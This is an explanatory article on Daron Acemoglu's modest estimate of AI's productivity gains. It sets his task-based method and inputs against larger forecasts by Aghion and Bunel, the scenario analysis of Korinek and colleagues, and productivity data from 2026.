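# Daron Acemoglu's modest forecast for AI, and whether governments should plan for AGI

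## What is the dispute, and what view of technology does Acemoglu bring to it?

Economists disagree widely about how much artificial intelligence (AI) will add to output over the next ten years, and governments have to make plans that depend on the answer. Finance ministries project tax revenue and pension costs a decade or more ahead. Central banks estimate how fast the economy can grow without pushing up inflation, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) advises both. Their present methods will mostly work if AI changes the economy slowly and modestly. But if AI soon leads to machines that can do most paid work, a tax system that relies on wages could lose much of its base, and these institutions would have to start preparing before the evidence is conclusive.

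Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics for work on how institutions form and affect prosperity. He expects AI to raise US productivity by well under one percent over ten years, and he doubts that machines will soon be able to do most human work.

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, studies how AI much more powerful than today's could change growth and work, and argues that governments should prepare for several possible futures at once. In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and so has a stake in the dispute, announced that he would join its economic research team while on leave from the university.

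### Output, productivity and tasks

Much of the dispute depends on three measures that people easily confuse. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that an economy produces in a year. Labor productivity is GDP per worker or per hour of work. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labor and capital combined, and it rises when the same workers and machines produce more.

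In a hypothetical economy, ten workers and ten machines produce $1,000 worth of goods. Workers receive 60 percent of the income, and the owners of the machines receive 40 percent.

| What changes | GDP | GDP per worker | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,000 | $100 | – |
| One more worker and one more machine | $1,100 | $100 | unchanged |
| One more machine only | about $1,040 | about $104 | unchanged |
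| A better method, same workers and machines | $1,010 | $101 | up 1% |

Buying machines thus raises GDP and labor productivity but leaves TFP unchanged. This matters for AI because firms that adopt it also invest in computers and software. Acemoglu's 2024 estimate of a 0.66 percent gain over ten years is for TFP. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists it beside rival figures. In June 2026 he gave Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, figures of about 0.55 percent for the gain in TFP and 1 to 1.5 percent for the gain in GDP. The two are compatible because the GDP figure includes the extra investment.

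Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can match or exceed people at most economically valuable tasks. To analyze technology short of AGI, Acemoglu uses a task-based model he developed with the economist Pascual Restrepo. In this model, output comes from many tasks, such as welding a door or checking an invoice, each done by either labor or capital. Automation moves tasks from labor to capital. Technology can also create new tasks for people, which bring labor back into production.

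### The productivity bandwagon

Acemoglu presented this view of technology to general readers in *Power and Progress* (2023), a history of the past thousand years that he wrote with Simon Johnson, a former chief economist of the IMF. They argue against the belief, which they call the "productivity bandwagon", that wages rise automatically when technology makes an economy more productive. The belief has a basis in economic theory, since in the simplest textbook models any improvement in output raises wages in the same proportion.

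In *Rebalancing AI*, an article adapted from the book, Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) attribute the mistake to confusing average productivity with marginal productivity. Average productivity is total output divided by the number of workers, but employers decide whether to hire based on marginal productivity, which is the output one more worker would add. For example, the owner of a warehouse where ten people pack 1,000 boxes a day might install robots, keep two people to watch them, and ship 1,200 boxes. Output per worker would rise from 100 boxes to 600, but a third person would add almost nothing, so the owner would have no reason to hire one or to pay more.

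In their account, wages rise with productivity when two conditions are met. The technology must raise the demand for workers, either by creating new tasks or by cutting costs so much that the industry and related industries expand and hire. Workers must also have enough bargaining power, through unions, the vote or other employers who want them, to claim part of the gain.

### English cotton and American cars

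The English cotton industry went through both outcomes within about forty years. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) give the figures in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of raw cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work. Samuel Crompton's spinning machine, introduced around 1780, cut that to 2,000 hours, and by about 1795 it took 300. The supply of cheap yarn sharply increased demand for weavers, who still worked by hand, mostly at home. By some accounts, a weaver in the good years between 1780 and 1800 earned 40 shillings for a four-day week.

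Then the power loom automated weaving too. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833. Handloom weavers earned 240 pence a week in 1806 and 99 pence in 1820, while pay in the cotton factories stayed near 120 pence. After allowing for prices, the weavers' wages had more than halved. A parliamentary committee estimated that a weaver's weekly earnings bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. Hundreds of thousands of people kept weaving by hand because Lancashire had little other work. Spinning already ran on machines, so cheaper weaving created few spinning jobs, and the new factories employed only about 11,000 weavers in 1820, compared with 240,000 who worked by hand.

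The weavers got no help from politics, since fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832 and the law barred workers from bargaining collectively. Wages rose decisively only later in the century, as railways and heavy industry created new kinds of work and Parliament formally recognized trade unions in 1871. Loungani (2023) reports in *Live Long and Prosper*, a review of the book for the IMF's magazine, that British wages grew by more than 120 percent and productivity by 90 percent between 1840 and 1900.

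The cotton example supports the point about demand for workers better than the point about power. Weavers had no more political voice when they prospered before 1800 than they had in 1820, but by 1820 the machinery had changed.

Economists also disagree about how far the weavers' misfortune extended to other workers. Acemoglu and Johnson hold that real wages across Britain were roughly flat into the 1820s. Noah Smith, in the *Book review* on his blog Noahpinion, cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that real wages rose by about 12 percent between 1770 and 1820 and output per worker by about 16 percent. On those numbers, workers did benefit from rising productivity, and their wages grew slowly mainly because productivity did. The national picture depends on the choice of price index, as Acemoglu and Johnson acknowledge, but weavers' real wages collapsed whichever index is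 used.

Their second case is American manufacturing in the three decades after the Second World War, when factories automated quickly but wages still rose. In a 2022 lecture, also titled *Power and Progress*, they describe how car makers brought in numerically controlled machines, which follow coded instructions and so replace part of a machinist's skill. The United Auto Workers offered in 1965 to cooperate on policies to ensure that "greater technological progress will result in greater human progress". In practice the union fought the companies, General Motors above all, to keep jobs, to have operators trained for the new machines and to get new tasks onto the shop floor. Across the economy, the pay of less skilled workers grew at least as fast as pay at the top. Estimates in the lecture suggest this was because, from 1947 to 1987, new tasks largely made up for the work that machines took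 over. From 1987 to 2017, automation was much faster and new tasks arrived much more slowly.

The pattern ended around 1980, and some workers with little education earned less in 2000 than their counterparts had in 1980. Acemoglu and Johnson blame weaker unions, a business doctrine that put shareholders first, and digital technology that companies aimed at replacing workers. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, attributes the loss to policy choices, such as leaving the minimum wage unchanged for long periods, rather than to technology itself.

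Smith has a stronger objection to the postwar case. The unions of the 1960s bargained over training for machines that companies had already chosen, and he finds no example in the book of a union or government that pushed a firm to develop a different technology. This gap matters because the authors' remedy depends on steering innovation. They can point to Germany and Japan, where manufacturers also automated rapidly but retrained their workers and gave them new technical jobs. That comparison shows that similar machines can be used differently, but it is weaker evidence that anyone can choose in advance which machines inventors will produce.

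### So-so automation

Acemoglu and Johnson call technology that displaces workers but saves little "so-so automation". Their standard example is the self-checkout kiosk. The supermarket employs fewer cashiers, but customers now do the scanning themselves. Groceries do not become much cheaper, so shoppers have little extra money to spend at other businesses that might then hire the cashiers.

In the task-based model, automation can reduce total wages if it raises output only slightly. Total wages equal output multiplied by the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers. If output is 100 and the labor share is 60 percent, workers receive 60. If automation then lowers the share to 57 percent but raises output by 10 percent, workers receive 62.7. If it raises output by only 1 percent, they receive 57.6. Output must rise by about 5.3 percent for workers to break even.

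A mediocre machine can therefore harm workers more than an excellent one, and a low forecast for AI's productivity gains doesn't imply that AI will have little effect on the labor market. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) concluded from US data that large changes in wage inequality can accompany modest productivity gains.

In the book, Acemoglu and Johnson expect much AI to be of this kind. They reason that people are already good at most of what they do, and that much of their skill is tacit and tied to a particular setting, so an algorithm that merely replaces them will often perform no better and sometimes worse.

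The economist Joshua Gans, who has co-written two books on the economics of AI, rejects this. In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, he shares their worry about concentrated power but disputes two assumptions. The first is that present AI yields only small gains. Gans cites programmers whose productivity rose by as much as half with an AI coding assistant, and medical uses in which AI cuts error rates. He also argues that firms will reorganize around AI only where the benefit is large, because doing so is hard and expensive. The second assumption is that managers will think short-term and discard the knowledge of experienced staff. Gans counters with the book's own example of radiologists. AI experts once advised hospitals to stop training them, but hospitals continued, and demand for radiologists grew.

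Self-checkout is a fair reply to the argument about selection. A firm adopts a machine when it saves the firm money, and a supermarket saves money when its customers do unpaid work, so private profit does not guarantee a gain for the economy. Acemoglu's 2026 answer about the programmers was that research on AI's benefits overwhelmingly covers easy, well-defined tasks, which are not typical of the economy. He told Lichtenberg that for huge gains from automation "we really, really need something close to AGI". His answer weakens with each kind of messy, context-dependent work that AI learns to do well, and he accepts this when he says that AGI is "really relevant" to productivity projections.

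Evidence from before the chatbots on how managers behave is limited. Acemoglu told Michael Blanding, who profiled him for MIT, that one of his own studies found that workplaces that began recruiting AI specialists between 2010 and 2018 later reduced their other hiring. Smith quotes the same study's finding that AI had no discernible effect on jobs or wages across whole occupations and industries.

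### The direction of AI

If a technology's effects depend on what people build it to do, then predicting what AI will do to the economy requires first asking what people are building it to do. Acemoglu and Johnson think the leading companies are pursuing machine intelligence, meaning systems that equal people at one task after another, and that this goal favors automation. They would prefer machine usefulness. For example, AI could give an electrician expert help on the spot with an unfamiliar fault, or show a teacher where a particular pupil is stuck, so that each could do work that was previously out of reach. With their MIT colleague David Autor, they call this pro-worker AI, meaning AI that makes human skill and expertise more valuable, above all by creating new tasks. According to Axios' *How to make AI "pro worker"* (2024), Acemoglu told a gathering of current and former senior officials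 that this was possible, "but, unfortunately, that's not where we're heading."

Acemoglu and Johnson wanted governments to change the direction of technology through research funding, a stronger voice for workers and a tax code that stops favoring machines over employees. Without such a change, they expected higher productivity to do little for wages. In late 2023, Goldman Sachs was suggesting that AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade. Acemoglu and Johnson wrote that AI might modestly raise GDP growth in the medium term, but that its main effect within industrial countries would probably be more inequality.

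## How does Acemoglu reach a gain of about 0.7 percent in ten years?

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) estimates that AI will raise US TFP by at most 0.66 percent over ten years, or about 0.06 percent a year. Correcting for tasks that are hard for AI to learn lowers that limit to 0.53 percent. Acemoglu circulated drafts in April and May 2024 and published the paper in the journal *Economic Policy* the following year. The April draft put the gain at 0.71 percent, which is why Walsh's article for MIT's business school, *A new look at the economics of AI*, reports "roughly 0.7%". The calculation can be checked by hand, and its accuracy depends mostly on four inputs.

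### Four channels, two of them counted

In Acemoglu's task-based model, AI can raise productivity in four ways:

- Automation: AI sorts documents or summarizes text more cheaply than people do.
- Task complementarity: AI does part of a task, and people become more productive at the rest. A programmer who gets routine code from an AI assistant has more time for planning and debugging.
- Deeper automation: AI improves the performance of machines at tasks they already do. Software that already guards a computer network might catch more intrusions.
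- New tasks: in this paper, these include new ways of organizing production.

The estimate counts only automation and task complementarity. Acemoglu leaves out deeper automation because generative AI mostly affects tasks that robots and earlier software had not taken over. He leaves out new tasks partly because they are hard to measure, and partly because he expects few useful ones soon, given the industry's priorities.

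His estimate leaves out new tasks, which matters a great deal because he considers them an important part of how electricity and the internet raised productivity. He writes that "there are indeed much bigger gains to be had" from generative AI if the industry changes course. His estimate is therefore a forecast for the course he expects companies to take, and he does not present it as a limit on what the technology could do.

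### Hulten's theorem

Acemoglu quantifies the two channels with a version of a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. According to Hulten's theorem, a small productivity gain in one part of the economy raises aggregate productivity by that gain times that part's share of output.

Suppose an economy spends $1,000 to produce its output, and $50 of that pays for checking invoices. If AI makes the checking 10 percent cheaper, the economy saves $5 and can produce the same output for 0.5 percent less. That 0.5 percent is checking's share of total costs, 5 percent, multiplied by the 10 percent saving.

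The calculation counts only the direct saving because, for a small change, knock-on effects add almost nothing. Firms might check more invoices now that checking is cheaper, or move staff to other work. But in a competitive economy, they already spend on each input up to the point where another dollar would bring the same return anywhere, so moving a dollar from one use to another gains very little.

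In Acemoglu's version, the parts of the economy are tasks:

TFP gain = share of output from tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

In this formula, it makes no difference whether AI replaces a worker or helps one, as long as the task becomes cheaper. An impressive product can also have a tiny effect on the economy. If AI halves the cost of a task that accounts for a thousandth of output, TFP rises by only 0.05 percent.

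### Which tasks will AI affect?

Acemoglu builds the share of affected tasks from two inputs, and the average cost saving from two more.

| Input | Value | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| US labor tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 20% |
| Exposed tasks that are profitable to do with AI | × 23% | 4.6% |
| Labor cost saved on those tasks | × 27% | 1.24% |
| Labor's share of the cost of those tasks | × 0.535 | 0.66% |

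A task is exposed if AI could in principle perform it or substantially speed it up, whether or not using AI would be profitable. The exposure data come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. They took 19,265 tasks from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes about 1,000 occupations. Human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 then judged whether a language model, or software built on one, would cut the time a person needs for each task. The study did not predict when firms would adopt the technology.

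Acemoglu used the most detailed of the GPT-4 ratings, which grade how much of the work AI could do. He combined the tasks into occupations and weighted each occupation by its total pay, which gave him an exposed share of 20 percent. A different definition of exposure would have given a very different share. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that a language model alone could significantly speed up about 15 percent of tasks, and that software built on such models would raise this to between 47 and 56 percent. Acemoglu's final estimate of the gain is proportional to the exposed share.

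The 23 percent has a weaker basis. It comes from *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), which covers only computer vision, meaning software that interprets images. The paper gives the example of a small bakery where five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6 percent of their time checking food quality. A camera system that did the checking would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to build and maintain.

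To find out how common such cases are, they identified 414 visual tasks in US businesses outside farming. They surveyed people familiar with the tasks about how accurate a system would have to be, and modeled the cost of building one and running it for five years. They compared this cost with the wages firms of different sizes would save. At the costs of the time, firms could profitably automate work that accounted for only 23 percent of the pay for visual tasks.

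Acemoglu applies this percentage to every exposed task, including writing and programming. He concedes that this is "not an innocuous step" but says he had no comparable estimate for other kinds of AI. The percentage is probably too low for language models. It reflects costs at the time of the study, but he applies it to the next ten years. It also covers only systems good enough to replace a person at the task, while his figure for cost savings comes from experiments in which AI helped workers rather than replacing them. A firm that subscribes to a ready-made chatbot also avoids most of the development cost that makes the bakery's camera too expensive. Svanberg and colleagues found that automation would spread faster if suppliers sold AI as a service to many firms.

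Acemoglu also tried a higher figure for the share of exposed tasks that are profitable. If the cost of computer vision falls by 10 percent a year, that share might reach 30 percent, and the TFP gain would be about 0.9 percent. If every exposed task were profitable, the same arithmetic would give 2.9 percent. He agrees that only a larger share of affected tasks would make a sizable difference to the result.

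### How much does AI save?

Acemoglu estimates the saving on each task by averaging the results of two experiments. In one, reported in Noy and Zhang's *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 453 college-educated professionals did writing tasks typical of their jobs, and a random half had access to ChatGPT. According to MIT News, the participants included marketers, consultants and human resources staff, and the 20- to 30-minute tasks included drafting an email about a company reorganization. ChatGPT cut the average time by 40 percent and raised the quality scores by 18 percent.

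The other experiment took place in a real business. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied the introduction of an AI tool that suggested replies for customer service staff to send. Staff with the tool resolved customers' problems about 14 percent faster on average. Less skilled staff accounted for most of the gain, and the top fifth did not improve.

The average of 40 percent and 14 percent is 27 percent. Acemoglu left out a third experiment, by Sida Peng and three co-authors, in which programmers with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot finished a standard assignment 55.8 percent faster. He considered the assignment unusually well defined and too close to the material the assistant had learned from. Including it would raise the average saving to 36 percent and the TFP gain to 0.89 percent.

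The 27 percent saving applies only to labor costs, and most tasks also need equipment, software or office space. Acemoglu estimates that labor accounts for 53.5 percent of costs in the industries where exposed tasks occur, so AI reduces the full cost of an affected task by 14.4 percent. Multiplying this by the 4.6 percent of output affected gives a gain of 0.66 percent.

An average of two experiments is a weak basis for a forecast about a whole economy. The participants used early models (ChatGPT-3.5 in the writing tasks), and Acemoglu's formula keeps the saving at that level for ten years. He also ignores the improvement in writing quality. Both choices lower his figure. But savings in one workplace may not carry over even to a similar one. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that AI improved agents' exchanges with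 customers but did not resolve more of the customers' problems, and that it disrupted the work of the best agents.

Acemoglu gives two further reasons for treating 0.66 percent as an upper limit, though he does not subtract anything for either. The first is that a survey found fewer than 1.5 percent of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and smaller firms, which carry out many of the exposed tasks, may be slow to start. But that survey came three years before ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to adoption now. His stronger reason is that firms have to reorganize before they benefit from a major technology, and he cites research in which this phase lasted at least 20 years for digital technology.

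### Easy and hard tasks

Acemoglu lowers his estimate because some tasks are hard for AI to learn. A task is easy to learn if success is easy to observe and a fairly simple rule connects actions to results. A hard-to-learn task depends on context and has no objective measure of success from which AI can learn. Walsh gives the example of diagnosing a persistent cough. Acemoglu argues that AI has to learn such tasks mainly from the decisions of people who have done them, so it will tend to match their average performance.

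To estimate how many exposed tasks are easy, he and a research assistant sorted the verbs in the task descriptions. They counted "compute" and "transcribe" as easy, for example, and "advise" and "diagnose" as hard. They sorted broader categories of work in the same way and classified 500 tasks by hand. They trained a statistical model on those examples and applied it to all 4,089 exposed tasks. The model gave a 98 percent probability that keeping equipment service records is easy, but under 10 percent for interviewing credit card applicants. By this method, easy tasks account for about 73 percent of the pay for exposed work.

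No experiment had measured the savings on hard tasks, so Acemoglu chose a number. He assumed a labor saving of 7 percent, which is half of what Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found in customer service and about a quarter of his 27 percent. The correction is then:

0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 0.26 ≈ 0.80

0.66% × 0.80 ≈ 0.53%

The distinction between easy and hard tasks has little effect on this estimate, although it is central to Acemoglu's doubts about AI. The gain would be about 0.48 percent if AI saved nothing on hard tasks, and would return to 0.66 percent if it saved as much on them as on easy tasks. The distinction would matter far more in a forecast where AI affects most of the economy, because hard tasks would then make up a larger part of what is left to automate.

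### From productivity to GDP

To turn the TFP gain into a GDP gain, Acemoglu accounts for the extra investment that AI brings. He first assumes that the capital stock grows in proportion to the economy. Capital receives 43 percent of income in the private business sector, so the gain in GDP equals the gain in TFP divided by 0.57. A TFP gain of 0.66 percent therefore raises GDP by 1.16 percent, and a gain of 0.53 percent raises it by 0.93 percent.

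He then considers a larger investment response, based on his work with Restrepo on earlier automation. This raises the GDP gain to 1.4 percent with the correction for hard tasks and 1.56 percent without it. Both figures assume that firms complete the investment within ten years and that capital does not become more expensive. Consumers do not benefit from the whole increase in GDP, because money spent on equipment is not available for consumption, so Acemoglu treats the TFP figure as the better measure of their benefit.

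### Harmful new tasks, wages and inequality

GDP can also overstate AI's benefits if AI creates profitable work that leaves people worse off. Acemoglu's examples include deepfakes, addictive social media and AI-assisted cyberattacks. To estimate the possible scale, he uses an experiment on TikTok and Instagram by Leonardo Bursztyn and co-authors (2023). College students wanted an average of $53 to give up one of these platforms for a month while others kept using it, but would have paid $19 to have everyone in their network, including themselves, leave it. Each $53 that a platform could earn from a user therefore corresponds to a $19 loss in well-being, or 36 cents per dollar.

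He multiplies this by the revenue of the large social media and online advertising companies plus spending on cyberattacks and defenses against them, which together equal about 2 percent of US GDP. If AI added that much harmful activity, GDP would rise by 2 percent, while welfare would fall by the equivalent of 0.72 percent of GDP. This shows that GDP and welfare can move in opposite directions, but it is not a forecast. The 2 percent includes all of Google's advertising revenue, much of which has nothing to do with manipulation, and Acemoglu calls the numbers "merely suggestive".

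Acemoglu finds that AI will probably not widen wage inequality as much as earlier automation did, because the tasks exposed to AI are spread more evenly across education groups. But he sees no sign that AI will reduce inequality, and he expects real pay to fall slightly for women with little education. He also expects capital's share of national income to rise by about 0.3 percentage points.

### The limits of the method

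Hulten's theorem is a first-order approximation, so it is accurate for small changes but less so for larger ones. Suppose firms always spend the same fraction of their budget on each kind of task, and so do more of whatever becomes cheaper. With Acemoglu's inputs, allowing for this adds only about 0.05 percentage points to the 0.66. But if AI cut the cost of half of all tasks by 90 percent, the formula would give a saving of 45 percent, while the true saving under the same assumption would be 68 percent. If firms could not do more of the cheap tasks without also doing more of the expensive ones, the saving would stay at 45 percent. For a change that large, the saving depends on how easily firms can substitute one task for another, which the formula leaves out.

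The estimate also covers only cheaper ways of doing existing tasks. Acemoglu mentions that AI could change science, and cites advances in predicting protein shapes and finding new crystal structures. He leaves this possibility out because such large-scale advances "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame". He made this judgment in 2024, and his calculation doesn't test it. If AI did speed up research, productivity could keep rising across the economy, including in tasks that AI never performs.

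Acemoglu also leaves AGI out of the paper. He writes that he cannot completely rule out a rapid transformation of the economy but sees no evidence of one so far. His inputs describe AI that affects 4.6 percent of the economy and makes that part 14.4 percent cheaper. If AI instead took over 80 percent of tasks and cut their labor costs by 80 percent, the same calculation would give a gain of 34 percent, though the approximation would no longer be reliable. His small result is therefore not evidence against AGI, because he assumed that AGI would not arrive within the decade.

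## Why do other economists get larger numbers, and what do the data show?

In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula as Acemoglu but estimated that AI would raise TFP by 6.8 percent over ten years, ten times his figure. Aghion shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for work on growth through innovation. The MIT Stone Center, which Acemoglu co-directs, lists both sets of inputs. The last column below shows how Acemoglu's result grows as Aghion and Bunel's values replace his, one after another.

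| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | TFP gain after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None changed | – | – | 0.66% |
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Exposed tasks that are profitable to do with AI | 23% | 50% | 4.3% |
| Labor cost saved on those tasks | 27% | 40% | 6.4% |
| Labor's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 6.8% |

Exposure makes the largest difference. Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent is slightly above Eloundou and colleagues' highest estimate of 56 percent, which assumes software built on language models. Acemoglu's 20 percent is low partly because he gave less weight to tasks that AI could do only in part.

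There is little direct evidence on profitability. Acemoglu's 23 percent is based on the costs of computer vision a few years ago, and 50 percent is plausible if costs keep falling or if suppliers spread them over many customers. The 40 percent saving is harder to defend. It equals the time ChatGPT saved in Noy and Zhang's writing experiment, but it is nearly three times the gain Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found in customer service.

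High exposure to AI does not guarantee a high growth forecast. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) includes a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, which estimates that 40 percent of labor income is exposed but predicts that AI will add only 0.15 percentage points a year to growth. Forecasts can also cover different decades. Goldman Sachs's forecast of 1.5 points a year covers the ten years after businesses have widely adopted AI.

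### Three scenarios to 2030

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), Korinek, Jones and colleagues compare three possible futures using a formula closely related to Acemoglu's. The Anthropic Institute published the paper in September. Charles Jones, a growth economist on leave from Stanford, has been an Anthropic employee since June 30, according to the author's note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), the Chinese translation of one of his journal articles.

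Anthropic has a stake in the result, and its data on how people use Claude help set the starting point of the scenarios. But the authors published their equations and an interactive version of the model, so a skeptic can enter other values. They also thank Acemoglu for comments on an earlier draft.

Their first-order formula for productivity is:

TFP gain ≈ labor share × share of tasks AI affects × share of that work done with AI × gain per use

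In the substantial scenario, this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3.2 percent. The 0.45 is a logarithm, which means the cost of the work falls by 36 percent. The full model gives a TFP gain of 3.1 percent.

The model also tracks who receives the gain. Some uses of AI help workers, while others automate their work and move the income from it to the owners of capital. In the model, AI affects only "cognitive" occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62 percent of US workers. People who lose these jobs have to look for others, often in unfamiliar occupations such as construction or nursing assistance. The search takes time, so unemployment rises.

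| By the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Uses that automate the work | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the last year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
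| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

GDP rises much more than TFP because AI attracts investment. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56 percent larger than it would be without AI. Workers receive 45 percent of an economy that is a third larger, so their total income is almost unchanged, and nearly all the gain goes to the owners of capital. Pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5 percent lower than without AI, while pay in all other occupations, where workers have become relatively scarce, is 34 percent higher.

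These results for workers depend heavily on two assumptions that have little to do with AI. One is how readily investors supply more capital when its return rises. If they respond only a third as strongly as the authors assume, the average wage in the extreme scenario ends up 9 percent below its path without AI, instead of 10 percent above. The other is how fast pay adjusts. If cognitive wages could fall at once, unemployment among cognitive workers would be only 2.6 percent instead of nearly one in five, but their pay would be 42 percent lower.

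The scenarios cover six years from 2024, while Acemoglu's estimate covers ten, so the modest scenario reaches his total gain in little more than half the time. Spread evenly over the years, the MIT Stone Center's figures for the three scenarios are 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 percentage points of TFP growth a year. Aghion and Bunel's estimate of 0.68 is higher than the figure for the substantial scenario.

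Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, and the 2030 inputs are their assumptions. They also asked 10,980 US adults what they expected and ran the answers through the model. The median result was a GDP gain of 8.6 percent by 2030, close to the substantial scenario. But about 30 percent of respondents thought AI would save no time even on tasks suited to it, while 49 percent thought it would cut the time at least in half.

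Economists are more cautious. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that economists in a survey expected GDP and TFP to stay close to historical trends until 2030 and gave exceptionally rapid AI progress a 14 percent chance. In the working paper on the survey, Tetlock and colleagues (2026) report a median forecast of 2.5 percent annual GDP growth. That is above the usual official and private projections of about 2 percent, but far below the extreme scenario.

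### The missing channels

Critics often object that Acemoglu's estimate counts only two of his own four channels. One of the omitted channels is what he calls deeper automation, which means improving work that machines already do. Electricity, machine tools and cheap steel raised productivity largely in this way. Critics also object that he leaves out faster research, and they find it inconsistent that he estimates the possible harm from bad new tasks, such as deepfakes, but not the benefit from good ones.

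The objection is fair, but it does not explain why other estimates are larger, because they are incomplete in much the same way as Acemoglu's. Aghion and Bunel put larger numbers into Acemoglu's formula. Korinek and colleagues also leave out improvements to tasks that machines did before 2024. Their model includes new tasks, but these return income to workers without themselves adding to output.

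Korinek and colleagues do include research and find that it adds little by 2030. They assume that research spending is a given share of GDP, so an economy that AI makes 5 percent larger spends 5 percent more on research. New ideas then arrive slightly faster, and productivity growth might rise from 1.00 to 1.05 percent a year. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. The same increase in research would eventually make it about 10 percent larger, but that would take decades.

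This result depends on assuming that AI helps research only as much as it enlarges the economy. It leaves out AI that is better at research than at other work, and discoveries that make AI itself better at automating tasks. The paper describes its figure as probably a lower bound, and Korinek has co-written another 2026 paper in which this feedback produces explosive growth.

The evidence on whether AI is speeding up research is mixed. In *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, Shenk (2026) found no clear acceleration in patents per researcher and no shortening of drug approval times. AI has since solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe moving fluids. This result undermines Acemoglu's 2024 judgment that large scientific advances from AI were unlikely within ten years. But productivity may still not rise within that period,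 because industry may need much longer to use a discovery.

### Rapid progress without explosive growth

Some economists expect AI to advance very quickly but still reject forecasts of 10 percent growth or more, mainly because the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If making a product takes one hour of office work and one hour of manual work, AI that does the office work instantly can at most double output per hour. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains that Michael Kremer built a theory of development on this idea in 1993. He called it the O-ring model, after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

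Jones makes a similar argument about "weak links", the tasks that people still have to do. He expects them to delay AI's effects but not prevent them. US GDP per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, and he thinks growth could eventually exceed 5 percent if AI automates nearly all the weak links.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call growth above 10 percent "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. They accept that standard growth theory allows an explosion, since machines that replace workers remove the limit that the supply of labor places on growth. But they argue that several conditions would all have to hold:

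- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, even as it becomes cheap, and do not shift their money to personal services or scarce physical goods.
- Customers can buy the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively.

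Moll has bet that US growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. That threshold is so high that Moll could win whether or not growth reaches 5 percent.

Their argument does not support Acemoglu's forecast either. Weak links can prevent explosive growth and still allow a gain many times larger than he expects. Ten years of growth at 4 to 5 percent would leave GDP 21 to 34 percent larger than ten years at 2 percent, while Acemoglu expects a GDP gain of 1 to 1.5 percent.

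### The economy as measured

US labor productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, but manufacturing productivity rose at a rate of only 0.3 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). An annual rate is how much productivity would grow if the quarter's pace continued for a full year, so it exaggerates brief ups and downs. Productivity was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

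Neither figure can confirm or refute Acemoglu's estimate. Labor productivity also rises when firms buy more equipment, and his forecast adds only about 0.06 percentage points to annual TFP growth, while ordinary changes from one quarter to the next are many times larger. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios all start from the same readings for mid-2026 and diverge mostly after 2027, so current data cannot distinguish between them.

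Four economists at the Federal Reserve looked for more specific signs of AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They concluded, from analysis done mostly in June, that its effect on overall productivity growth had been small so far. Productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they attribute this mostly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They still think large and lasting productivity effects are likely.

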